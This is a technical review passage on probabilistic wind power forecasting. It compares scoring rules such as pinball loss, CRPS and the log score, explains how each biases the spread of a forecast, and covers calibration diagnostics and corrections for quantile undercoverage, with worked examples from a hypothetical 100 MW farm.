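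Searching for the standard deviation that minimises the pinball loss in each hour gives the same result as multiplying that hour's absolute forecast error by a constant, about 1.2. If the forecast misses by 2 metres per second, the best standard deviation is 2.4. If it misses by 0.1, the best value is 0.12, even if the weather was very unpredictable and the small error was luck. The support vector model then learns to predict these rescaled errors.

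Absolute errors can be a good basis for estimating spread if they are multiplied by the right constant. For Gaussian errors with a true standard deviation *s*, the mean absolute error is 0.80*s* and the median absolute error is 0.67*s*, so recovering *s* requires factors of 1.25 and 1.48 respectively. The pinball loss instead gives a factor of 1.20 in both cases.

For a Laplace shape, the best *b* for a single error satisfies

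(1 + |*e*|/*b*) exp(−|*e*|/*b*) = 3/4,

which gives *b* ≈ 1.04|*e*|. The correct factor is 1 if the second step learns the mean of the absolute errors and 1.44 if it learns the median. The next table shows what would happen if the errors really had the assumed shape and the second step learned the mean or median perfectly.

| Shape | Second step learns | Fitted spread / true spread | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
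|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean | 0.96 | 48.2% | 88.5% |
| Gaussian | Median | 0.81 | 41.5% | 81.7% |
| Laplace | Mean | 1.04 | 51.4% | 90.9% |
| Laplace | Median | 0.72 | 39.3% | 81.0% |

In its usual form, support vector regression ignores errors below a small tolerance and penalises the rest in proportion to their size. This is close to minimising absolute error, so its predictions are probably nearer the median than the mean. The intervals would then be clearly too narrow, but the loss would hardly change. A spread 19% too small raises the expected loss by only 1% for a Gaussian, and a spread 28% too small raises it by 1.5% for a Laplace.

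This could be why the Laplace intervals were narrow and less well calibrated than those of quantile regression, but nobody has shown that it is. The explanation doesn't fit the 90% interval well, because the calculation predicts a shortfall of 9 percentage points there, whereas Sun and colleagues found the two methods similar. The short training period is another possible cause, because the errors in those 40 to 80 days may have been smaller than in the rest of the year.

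### Fitting one spread function to all hours

The problem goes away if the forecaster chooses a single function for the standard deviation and minimises the total loss over all hours. Among hours with the same inputs, the average of exp(−*e*²/(2σ²)) then has to equal 1/√2. For Gaussian errors with true standard deviation *s*, this average is

1/√(1 + *s*²/σ²),

which equals 1/√2 only if σ = *s*. The fit recovers the true spread, provided that the shape is right, the function is flexible enough and there are enough data.

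Gneiting and colleagues had already fitted a spread this way in 2004, to forecast hourly wind speed two hours ahead at Vansycle, Oregon, next to the Stateline wind farm. Their forecast distribution was a Gaussian with the probability below zero moved to zero. The Gaussian's standard deviation was a linear function of how much the wind had recently changed at three measuring towers. They fitted the mean and standard deviation together by minimising the total CRPS over the previous 45 days.

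From May to November 2003, the intervals had close to the intended coverage at all levels. The 90% intervals were on average about 18% narrower than those of a standard time-series model that used only measurements from Vansycle. Gneiting and colleagues also tried fitting the mean first by least squares and then the spread by minimising the total CRPS. This made the forecasts only slightly worse, so the mean and spread can be fitted separately as long as the second step uses the total loss.

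### Combining several shapes

In *Multi-distribution ensemble probabilistic wind power forecasting*, Sun, Feng and Zhang (2020) extended the two-step method to wind power, forecasting one to six hours and one day ahead at seven simulated sites in Texas. Each forecast quantile is a weighted average of the Gaussian, gamma and Laplace quantiles at the same level.

One version optimises the weights and standard deviations together. It reduced the pinball loss by up to 20.5% compared with the single shapes and two simpler ways of averaging them. The other version optimises the standard deviations first and then the weights, and it reduced the loss by up to 8.5%. The sequential version was better at one hour ahead, and the joint version was better from two hours ahead.

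Sun and colleagues still optimised each hour separately, so the joint version fits three standard deviations and two free weights to a single outcome, which makes the earlier problem worse. The benchmarks again omitted maximum likelihood and a spread function fitted to the total loss, and this time they also omitted quantile regression. None of the three distribution shapes has an upper limit, although wind power is limited.

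Averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions. Suppose one forecast puts all its probability on 0 MW and another puts it all on 100 MW. With equal weights, the averaged quantiles are all 50 MW, whereas a mixture gives a 50% chance of each extreme. Only the mixture makes sense when a storm might shut down the farm.

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) models wind speed with mixtures of a truncated Gaussian for low speeds and a heavier-tailed distribution for high ones. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) starts from a weather ensemble, which is a set of slightly different weather forecasts. It turns each forecast into a Gaussian for power and then combines the Gaussians. For each forecast horizon, it fits the combination by minimising the mean CRPS.

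Neural networks can also predict the parameters directly. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Mihalina, 2026) describes this as a popular method for correcting weather forecasts. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation, and training minimises the mean CRPS over the whole training set, so each hour doesn't need a separate search.

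Baran and Mihalina added a penalty for wide intervals to the CRPS. In their tests on temperature forecasts, this made the intervals 8 to 12.5% narrower without worsening the CRPS, but it slightly reduced coverage.

A network can also output the parameters of a mixture distribution. Besher and colleagues describe a wind power model by Zhang and colleagues (2020) that combines several beta distributions to keep the forecast within the farm's limits. Developers often train such networks by maximum likelihood, but training can become unstable when data are scarce or a component collapses.

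## How other scoring rules shape the forecast

The log score, which maximum likelihood minimises, is a proper scoring rule like the pinball loss and the CRPS. If a model could represent the true distribution and had unlimited data, every strictly proper score would lead to the same forecast. Real models have the wrong shape or too little data, so some error remains, and the choice of score determines which errors are penalised least. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that some popular scores favour forecasts that are too narrow, while others favour forecasts that are too wide.

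### What each score needs

The log score is

−log *f*(*y*),

where *f* is the forecast density and *y* the outcome. It depends only on the density at the value that occurred, so a forecast gets no credit for putting probability close by. The lumps of probability at zero output and full capacity have no density, so a forecaster has to use their probabilities there and the density everywhere else. A list of quantiles has no density either until someone chooses how to fill the gaps.

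The quadratic score also uses the density:

−2*f*(*y*) + ∫ *f*(*z*)² d*z*.

The integral penalises very concentrated forecasts. Without it the score would not be proper.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean *m* and variance *V*:

log *V* + (*y* − *m*)²/*V*.

For a Gaussian forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the log score minus a constant. When forecasts can take other shapes, it is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

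The interval score needs two quantiles. For a central interval from *l* to *u* that leaves out a probability α, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* misses the interval).

The interval score equals the summed pinball loss of the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. For an 80% interval (α = 0.2), each megawatt of width adds 1 to the score, and each megawatt by which the observed power falls outside the interval adds 10.

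The CRPS accepts almost any format. If the forecast is a set of samples *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, the score is

average of |*xᵢ* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|,

where the second average runs over all pairs, including each sample paired with itself. Suppose the samples are 30, 45 and 60 MW and the farm produces 50 MW. The averages are 11.7 and 13.3 MW, so the CRPS is 5 MW.

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the scale above a threshold *t*:

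∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*, for *z* from *t* upwards.

*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) shows that this score is the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below *t* to *t*, in both the forecast and the outcome. With a threshold of 80 MW, samples of 60, 75 and 90 MW become 80, 80 and 90 MW. If the farm produces 95 MW, the score is 9.4 MW. The score doesn't depend on how the forecast divides its probability below 80 MW.

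The next table shows how the scores change when the output is far from the forecast mean. The forecast for the imaginary 100 MW farm is a Gaussian with a mean of 45 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, so an output of 95 MW is five standard deviations above the mean.

| Score | Output 45 MW | Output 65 MW | Output 95 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 2.3 | 14.5 | 44.4 |
| Interval score, 80% interval | 25.6 | 97.5 | 397.5 |
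| Threshold-weighted CRPS, above 80 MW | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Log score | 3.2 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 4.6 | 8.6 | 29.6 |
| Quadratic score | −0.052 | 0.017 | 0.028 |

The scores have different units, so only comparisons along a row make sense. When the outcome is far from the forecast, each extra megawatt of error adds about 1 MW to the CRPS. The log and Dawid–Sebastiani scores grow with the square of the error here. The quadratic score barely changes between 65 and 95 MW because the density is already low at 65 MW. It cannot exceed 0.0282 for this forecast.

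The log score becomes infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density. A single output of 86 MW would make a year's average score infinite if that hour's distribution stopped at 85 MW. Buchweitz and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about this penalty. Supporters say it makes forecasters consider every possible event, while critics object to assigning arbitrary tiny probabilities just to avoid it.

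### Too wide or too narrow

For the CRPS, the central result has a short proof. Let *G* be the true distribution function. At any value *z*, the outcome is at or below *z* with probability *G*(*z*), so the expected squared gap in the CRPS is

(*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))² + *G*(*z*)(1 − *G*(*z*)).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. The expected extra score for forecasting *F* instead of *G* is therefore

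*d*(*F*, *G*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))² d*z*.

Swapping *F* and *G* leaves this distance unchanged. Stretching both distributions by a factor σ multiplies it by σ, just as a change of units would. Now write *G*(σ) for the true distribution stretched by a factor σ greater than 1. Swapping the two distributions and then shrinking both by σ gives

*d*(*G*(σ), *G*) = *d*(*G*, *G*(σ)) = σ × *d*(*G*(1/σ), *G*).

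For any distribution shape with a finite mean, a forecast twice as wide as the true distribution raises the expected CRPS exactly twice as much as a forecast half as wide as the true distribution.

The same argument gives the opposite result for the quadratic score, whose extra loss is the squared distance between the forecast and true densities. Stretching both densities by a factor σ divides that distance by σ, so the score penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. The argument fails for the log score because its extra loss changes when the two distributions swap places, and the result then depends on the distribution's shape. Buchweitz and colleagues show that, for errors in spread, the log score penalises the narrower forecast more for normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions. It penalises the wider forecast more for the inverse gamma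 distribution and both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution.

The table gives the extra expected score when the true distribution is standard normal and the forecast has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

| Score | Standard deviation doubled | Standard deviation halved |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Log score | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 0.636 | 1.614 |
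| Quadratic score | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Interval score, 80% interval | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Interval score, 98% interval | 4.0 | 9.1 |

The forecast's 90% interval covers 99.9% of outcomes if the standard deviation is doubled and about 59% if it is halved. The CRPS gives a better score to the narrower forecast, though few grid operators would choose it.

The three interval scores show where this preference comes from. Each is a multiple of the pinball loss at two levels. At levels 0.1 and 0.9, the wide forecast has the higher loss, but at 0.01 and 0.99 the narrow forecast's loss is more than twice the wide one's. The CRPS also includes the extreme levels, but they contribute little to the total. A forecaster who fits one spread parameter to the pinball loss can therefore get a wider or narrower forecast by changing the levels.

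The result also depends on how equal errors are defined. Doubling and halving the width are equal errors as ratios. If the forecasts are instead 50% too wide and 50% too narrow, the extra CRPS is 0.028 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one, so the wide forecast scores better. The wide forecast has the better log score under either definition. The CRPS therefore does not always reward overconfidence.

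Stretching a wind power distribution can also push it below zero or above full capacity, so the theorem is only a guide for wind power. Buchweitz and colleagues found the predicted pattern in real forecasts from other fields. Among ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths, the four with the widest distributions ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. The researchers also compared 30 climate models with observed summer temperature extremes. Where a model's spread was too large by some factor, making it too small by the same factor improved the average CRPS for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, making it too large by the same factor improved the log score for all 30.

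Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting of the values makes the CRPS symmetric for errors in both level and spread. The ordinary CRPS penalises forecasts that are 5 MW too high and 5 MW too low equally, but not forecasts with doubled and halved spreads. A weight of 1/*z* makes the penalties for doubled and halved spreads equal, but it then penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high.

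### Wrong shapes and short records

Suppose the standard deviation of the farm's forecast errors is 5 MW on steady days and 20 MW on gusty days. The two kinds of day are equally common, but the model has no input that distinguishes them. It has to use one Gaussian for all days, although the true distribution of errors is a mixture of two Gaussians.

| Fitted by minimising | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Coverage |
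|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 11.5 MW | ±18.9 MW | 83% |
| Log score | 14.6 MW | ±24.0 MW | 88% |

Both scores are proper and both fits have unlimited data, yet one fit's standard deviation is 27% larger than the other's. Quantiles fitted separately with the pinball loss would give the correct interval, ±25.6 MW, because they don't have to follow a Gaussian shape.

When the assumed distribution has the right shape, fitting with the log score gives more precise estimates from a short record than fitting with the CRPS. For Gaussian errors with a known mean, fitting the standard deviation with the CRPS takes about 24% more observations to match the log score's precision. Fitting the mean takes only about 5% more.

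Unusual hours can reverse that advantage. Suppose 99 hourly errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and a storm shuts the farm down in the hundredth hour, when the forecast was 100 MW. The standard deviation that gives the best log score rises to 14.1 MW, while the one that gives the best CRPS rises only to 10.2 MW. The CRPS gives the better estimate if the shutdown was a recording error. If such storms really happen about once in 100 hours, neither Gaussian describes the risk well, but the wider one understates it less.

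Scores also differ in how much weight they give to different hours. If the true spread is 2 MW on a calm day and 16 MW on a windy one, a forecast that doubles the spread raises the CRPS eight times as much on the windy day, but raises the log score by the same amount on both days. A model trained on the CRPS in megawatts can therefore reduce its loss only slightly by improving its forecasts for calm hours.

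### The Belgian offshore comparison

Bruninx and colleagues compared four models with different training objectives. They used hourly data from nine farms, training the models on 2021 to 2023 and testing them on 2024. Every model received the same five weather forecasts for one point in the middle of the offshore zone.

The first model uses boosted trees trained on the pinball loss, with a conformal step that adjusts the intervals using held-out data. The second uses boosted trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian by minimising the log score. The third is a diffusion model, also built with boosted trees, that learns to turn random noise into plausible power values. The researchers drew 50 samples from it for each hour. The baseline is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also produces Gaussian forecasts here. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage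 of capacity, averaged over the farms.

| Model | All hours | Below cut-in speed | Cut-in to rated speed | Rated to cut-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 5.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Boosted Gaussian, log score | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian process | 6.3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The printed formula for the CRPS lacks the factor 2, but the calculation probably included it. The scores are about 70% of the mean absolute error, which is too high for a plain average of pinball losses.

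Quantile regression beat the boosted Gaussian at all nine farms. The diffusion model beat quantile regression at seven and tied at two, but only by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. It also needed careful tuning. With default settings it clearly overfit, and its CRPS was 1.8% on the training data and 6.0% on the test data.

Bruninx and colleagues suspect that the assumed Gaussian shape made the two Gaussian models perform worse. These models were less well calibrated in every part of the power curve, especially below cut-in and above rated speed, where the distribution of output is lopsided. The scores mostly fit this explanation. Between cut-in and rated speed, the boosted Gaussian was only 0.2 points behind quantile regression, but below cut-in its CRPS was twice as high.

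The training score could also have contributed to that gap. Suppose that, when the forecast wind is just below cut-in, the imaginary farm produces nothing in 90% of hours and 20 MW in the other 10%. A Gaussian fitted with the log score has a mean of 2 MW and a standard deviation of 6 MW, which gives a 37% chance of negative output. A Gaussian fitted with the CRPS shrinks to a single point at 0 MW, which has an expected CRPS of 2.0 MW, compared with 3.0 MW for the log-score fit. The log score rules out the single point because every output of 20 MW would then incur an infinite penalty.

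In this example, changing only the training score cuts the CRPS by a third, but the resulting forecast rules out the 20 MW that occurs in one hour out of ten. The Belgian comparison changed the shape and the training score together, so its results don't show how much the pinball loss contributed. Training the same boosted Gaussian on the CRPS would help separate their effects.

### Changing only the training score

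Wessel and colleagues compared scoring rules for fitting wind speed forecasts. They took 48-hour forecasts from the UK Met Office's 18-member ensemble and corrected them for 124 weather stations. Their model predicts the location and spread of a distribution from the ensemble's mean, its standard deviation and the time of year. They fitted the same model with different scores, for both a normal and a logistic distribution truncated at zero. They used 21 months of data for training and the next 15 for testing.

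For both shapes, training on the log score gave a worse CRPS and a worse threshold-weighted CRPS than training on the CRPS. Wessel and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same. A model can be expected to do somewhat better on the measure it was trained on, so this doesn't prove that the CRPS-trained forecasts are better for every purpose.

They also trained the model on the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile of wind speed. The weighted score improved by about 0.8% on average for the lower threshold and 1.3% for the higher one. But the ordinary CRPS got worse, and with the higher threshold it rose by 3.6% for the truncated normal and 2.9% for the truncated logistic. The model could adjust only a location and a spread, so it could fit high speeds better only by fitting ordinary speeds less well.

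When Wessel and colleagues trained the truncated normal on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score, it kept nearly all of its improvement at high speeds, and its CRPS rose by only 1.6%. Training on the weighted score also needs a lot of data, because few observations lie above a high threshold. It improved the weighted score consistently only when the researchers pooled enough stations, and it brought little benefit at individual stations. Tuning a model to rare events at a single wind farm may therefore bring little benefit too.

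Multiplying the CRPS by a weight that depends on the outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma. If high winds get twice the weight, the forecast with the lowest expected score doubles their odds. Wessel and colleagues tested a weight that rises with the observed speed. On the windiest cases, the model trained with this weight had a 26% better CRPS than one trained without it. Over all cases, it was 18% worse at predicting whether the wind would exceed the threshold, because it forecast strong winds far too often.

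### Weather models trained on the CRPS

The CRPS has also become a common training objective for the weather models whose output wind forecasters use as input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) developed one such model, AIFS-CRPS, a neural network with 229 million parameters (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). It takes the current state of the atmosphere and random noise, and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this with different noise produces an ensemble.

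The ordinary sample formula is biased for the small ensembles used in training, which have only two or four members. Its average distance between members includes each member's zero distance from itself, so it understates the spread. With two members and a normally distributed truth, the formula's expected value is lowest when the members' standard deviation is only 38% of the true one. A "fair" version removes this bias by averaging only over pairs of different members.

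The fair CRPS also has a flaw. If one of two members equals the outcome exactly, the score is zero no matter where the other member is. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. With this mixture, the spread that scores best in the same example with a normal distribution is about 95% of the true spread.

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from a network trained on the CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. The network scored 5 to 20% better for most variables above the surface, though it was sometimes worse in the stratosphere. It also kept small weather features that an earlier version, trained on squared error, gradually blurred over ten days. Squared error causes this blurring because it penalizes a sharp feature in the wrong place more than a smooth average.

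Outside the tropics, the new ensemble was too spread out for several variables. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the CRPS, because the spread depended on the ensemble's starting conditions as well as the loss. Those conditions included disturbances that ECMWF had designed for its physics-based model, and Lang and colleagues think these were too large for the more accurate network. Early tests with revised disturbances gave better calibration.

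ECMWF began running AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its AIFS weather model, operationally on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). It runs once per forecast step for each member, whereas a diffusion model has to run many times. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, it was also more accurate than diffusion models in tests, and NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted CRPS training for their own weather models.

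The CRPS at each location doesn't measure whether the whole map looks realistic. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) showed this in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, using sine waves with random positions. The average CRPS was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the right wavelength, because the distribution at each point was the same. With a loss that scores large and small patterns separately, they could identify the correct wavelength. Using that loss in AIFS-CRPS removed unrealistic small-scale variation and left the forecast scores almost unchanged.

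*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares the CRPS with two versions of the energy score, using the same network and data. The energy score replaces the distances between single values in the CRPS's sample formula with distances between whole maps (the global version) or neighbourhoods. Skill did not differ noticeably outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the global version did somewhat worse than the CRPS.

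In further tests, the weight given to each spatial scale and variable often mattered as much as the method used to separate the scales. These tests used smaller models on a coarse grid of about 110 km, so the differences could change at full resolution. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) also combines scores, adding an energy score for spatial patterns to the fair CRPS.

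ECMWF switched its operational ensemble to the multi-scale loss on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* lists wind at 100 metres, close to the hub height of many turbines, among the ensemble's outputs. But the grid spacing is about 31 km, so a wind farm still needs a local model to turn those winds into power.

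## Why a low pinball loss does not guarantee calibration

Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested several models on 24-hour-ahead forecasts for the British wind farm Kelmarsh in 2024. Boosted trees trained on the pinball loss gave 90% intervals that contained only 83% of outputs, while TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, reached the intended 90%. Yet the boosted trees had a slightly better interval score, 0.56 of capacity against 0.58. For a fixed interval level, that score is a multiple of the pinball loss.

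Good coverage did not ensure a good score either. Persistence intervals covered 89% of outputs but had a poor score of 1.47. Their average width was 109% of capacity, which was possible only because they extended beyond the farm's output limits.

### Splitting the average loss

Bentzien and Friederichs (2014), in *The quantile score and its decomposition*, split the average pinball loss into three parts:

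average loss = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast, which is the long-run quantile. To find the other two parts, the evaluator recalibrates the forecast. For example, the evaluator replaces every forecast of 76 MW with the quantile of the outputs in the hours that had that forecast. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration reduces the loss. Resolution is the loss of the constant forecast minus the loss of the recalibrated one, so it measures how well the forecast separates different situations.

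Few forecasts repeat exactly in real data, so *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses isotonic regression. Among replacement values that never fall as the original forecast rises, this method finds those with the lowest loss.

Suppose the imaginary 100 MW farm has two equally common kinds of day. On calm days, its output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 MW, and on windy days anywhere from 60 to 100 MW. The correct 0.9 quantile is 36 MW on calm days and 96 MW on windy days. The table compares three forecasts of the 0.9 quantile, with losses in megawatts.

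| Forecast | Coverage | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 92 MW | 90% | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Right kind of day 95% of the time, calibrated | 90% | 0 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Right kind of day every time, 4 MW too low | 80% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The last forecast has the lowest loss, although outputs exceed it twice as often as they should. Always identifying the kind of day improves resolution by 1.1 MW, while the bias adds only 0.2 MW to the loss. A similar trade-off helps explain how a team with biased forecasts finished second in a 2024 forecasting competition.

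Miscalibration raises the expected pinball loss only slightly because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Here a coverage error of 10 percentage points adds 0.2 MW to the expected loss, and an error of 5 points adds 0.05 MW.

A check of overall coverage can also miss miscalibration. If the forecast is 32 MW on calm days and 100 MW on windy days, its coverage is 80% on calm days and 100% on windy days, which averages 90%. The loss is again 2.0 MW, including 0.2 MW of miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* separates unconditional miscalibration, which a constant shift would remove, from conditional miscalibration, which remains after the shift. This forecast has only conditional miscalibration, while the forecast that is always 4 MW too low has only unconditional miscalibration.

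### Too few data for the number of inputs

A model can be miscalibrated even if it has exactly the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for linear quantile regression on data that really follow a linear model. With *d* inputs, *n* independent observations and a level τ above 0.5, the coverage on new data is approximately

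τ − (τ − ½)*d*/*n*.

At level 0.9 with ten observations per input, this gives 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. The approximation applies when *d* and *n* are both large and *d*/*n* is small. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but the noise can have almost any smooth distribution.

A rough counting argument gives the same number. Take 1,000 observations and 100 inputs. The fitted surface passes through about 100 of the training points. At level 0.9, each point above the surface pulls it up with a force of 0.9, and each point below pulls it down with a force of 0.1, because these are the slopes of the pinball loss. A point on the surface can exert any force between 0.1 downwards and 0.9 upwards. If these forces are spread evenly over that range, they average 0.4 upwards. With 850 points below the surface and 50 above it, the forces balance:

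50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 850 × 0.1.

When the model is refitted with one point left out at a time, nearly all the points off the surface stay on the same side. Of the 100 points on it, about 90 were pulling the surface up, so it drops below them when they are left out. The other 10 end up below it. The refitted surface therefore covers the left-out point in 850 + 10 cases out of 1,000, or 86%.

Low quantiles are biased by the same amount in the opposite direction. At level 0.1, about 14% of new outputs would fall at or below the forecast, so an 80% interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles would contain only 72% of them. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues with 90 inputs and 300 observations, more than 20% of outcomes exceeded the estimated 0.9 quantile, which is consistent with the formula's prediction of 22%.

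Bai and colleagues traced the undercoverage to errors in the input coefficients, which always reduce coverage in their setting. Errors in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, but the coefficient errors outweigh them. A model with more inputs than observations can pass through every training point. Bai and colleagues proved that, for symmetric noise, coverage then falls to about 50% at any quantile level above 0.5. In their tests on real data, undercoverage was severe for neural networks and milder for linear models.

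For a linear wind model with 50 inputs and a year of hourly data, the formula gives a bias of 0.2 percentage points at level 0.9. With 100 inputs and 60 days of data, it gives 2.8 points. The true bias is probably larger in both cases, because neighbouring hours are not independent.

### Correcting the bias with the same data

A forecaster can compensate by training for a higher level. Solving the approximation for the level that gives 90% coverage, with *d*/*n* = 0.1, yields

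(0.9 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.944.

Gibbs and colleagues write this adjustment with 1 − *d*/(2*n*) in the denominator. This is presumably a misprint, because it would lower the level to 0.895 and worsen the undercoverage.

In their own method, Gibbs and colleagues replace the formula with a leave-one-out check. For each candidate level, the forecaster leaves out each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest and counts how often the forecast covers the left-out observation. The forecaster then picks the level at which this share is closest to 90%. Done directly, the check would require 1,000 fits for 1,000 observations. Gibbs and colleagues proved that one fit is enough, because each point's dual variable, which measures how strongly the point pulls on the fitted surface, shows whether a fit without that point would cover it.

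In simulations, changing the level restored coverage when *d*/*n* was at most 0.1. With more inputs, even a level close to 1 gave too little coverage. The researchers therefore added ridge regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, and tuned its strength together with the level. When several combinations gave the right coverage, they chose the one whose misses were least correlated with the inputs.

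A second method fixes the intercept at a trial value, refits the other coefficients and selects the intercept by the same check. It also needs regularisation when there are many inputs. The third adapts full conformal prediction, which adds a guess for the new outcome to the training data and refits the model. The new version drops the randomisation that the older one used to get exact coverage, but it still needs extra computation for every forecast.

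All three methods reach the intended coverage in the limit, as the numbers of inputs and observations grow in a fixed ratio. They also gave reliable coverage on simulated and real data, but their interval widths differed considerably.

The theory assumes independent observations, but wind power outputs in neighboring hours are related. If the noon output is left out but the 11 am and 1 pm outputs stay in the training data, predicting noon is too easy a test. Leaving out whole weeks would be more realistic, but the one-fit shortcut applies to leaving out single observations.

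### Flexible models can trade calibration for loss

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) proved that a sufficiently flexible model is never well calibrated on its training data when it reaches the lowest training loss. For any forecast that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, there is another with a lower pinball loss at every quantile level but worse calibration.

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.9 quantile of 60 MW for each of ten hours. The farm produces 40 MW in nine of them and 80 MW in the tenth. Coverage is exactly 90%, and the total loss is 9 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 36 MW. A more flexible model could raise the forecast to 80 MW in the tenth hour alone, which would halve the loss to 18 MW but raise coverage to 100%.

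The pinball loss is proper, but a flexible model can lower its loss on a particular set of hours by fitting their noise.

Chung and colleagues also found, in a synthetic example, that a neural network's loss on test data kept falling while its calibration on that data got worse. When the validation loss reached its minimum, where developers normally stop training, the intervals were too narrow for the true noise. Regularisation did not solve the problem. The network was probably still getting better at separating situations, which reduced the loss by more than the growing miscalibration raised it. The table of calm and windy days shows the same effect.

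### Training for calibration directly

Chung and colleagues proposed four alternatives. The first uses the errors of a point forecast. For each training case, it calculates the quantiles of the errors in similar cases. It then trains a regression model of any kind to predict those quantiles. This works poorly with hundreds of inputs, because few cases are similar in every respect.

The second is a loss that depends on the current coverage. If fewer than 90% of outcomes are at or below the forecast 0.9 quantile, the loss is the average distance by which outcomes exceed it, counting zero for those that don't. If more than 90% are, the loss is the average distance by which outcomes fall below it, again counting zero for the rest. The loss is zero when coverage is exactly 90%. An added term penalises interval width, but only when the intervals cover too many outcomes, and the user sets the balance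 between the two terms. Without the width term, the model could forecast the long-run quantiles regardless of the weather.

The third alternative averages the interval score over all central intervals, which amounts to training on the pinball loss with more weight on the outer quantiles. The fourth builds each training batch from cases with similar inputs, so the model has to do well within groups as well as overall.

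The table gives the average gap between stated and observed probabilities, in percentage points. The first column covers eight public datasets, several with only a few hundred rows. The second covers ten measurements from a nuclear fusion experiment, each with 468 inputs.

| Training method | Public datasets | Fusion data |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Calibration loss with width penalty | 5.5 | 3.3 |
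| Interval score | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Quantiles of errors in similar cases | 3.8 | Not tested |

The loss was not the only difference. In a separate test on the public datasets, grouping similar cases in each batch reduced the average gap of the pinball-trained network from 7.5 to 6.1 points. Switching to the calibration loss without grouping also reduced the gap to 6.1 points, and doing both reduced it to 5.0.

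The method based on similar cases had the lowest pinball loss on the public test data, although the competing network was trained to minimise that loss. This suggests that the network overfitted, and that the pinball loss was still a sensible way to compare the finished models.

In *A novel day-ahead regional and probabilistic wind power forecasting framework*, Jonkers, Nieves Avendano and colleagues (2024) repeat a warning from earlier wind research that the pinball loss slightly favours sharpness over calibration. This can be true of models fitted to limited data, but it is not true of the expected loss at a single quantile level. The CRPS gives better scores to narrow distributions than to equally wrong wide ones, but that is a separate effect. Jonkers and colleagues kept the pinball loss as their measure and corrected the quantiles after training.

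### When the farm changes

Even a well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when conditions change. In one of the four Swedish price regions that Jonkers and colleagues studied, wind capacity more than doubled during the test year. Dividing output by capacity removes the simplest effect of this growth, but new turbines may be in windier places or have different power curves. The researchers therefore gave their neural network a map of turbine capacity alongside the weather maps.

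Outages and curtailment, when a farm deliberately produces less than it could, cause a different problem. If a farm at full output is ordered to halve its production, a model trained on that hour learns that strong wind can mean 50% output. Bruninx and colleagues removed hours with known curtailment orders, 2.3% of the observations, from their Belgian training data. For curtailments without a public record, they grouped hours by wind speed and removed outputs below the 5th percentile of each group, another 3.1 to 3.6% of the data. Such a filter can also remove genuine low outputs, which would make the lowest forecast quantiles too high.

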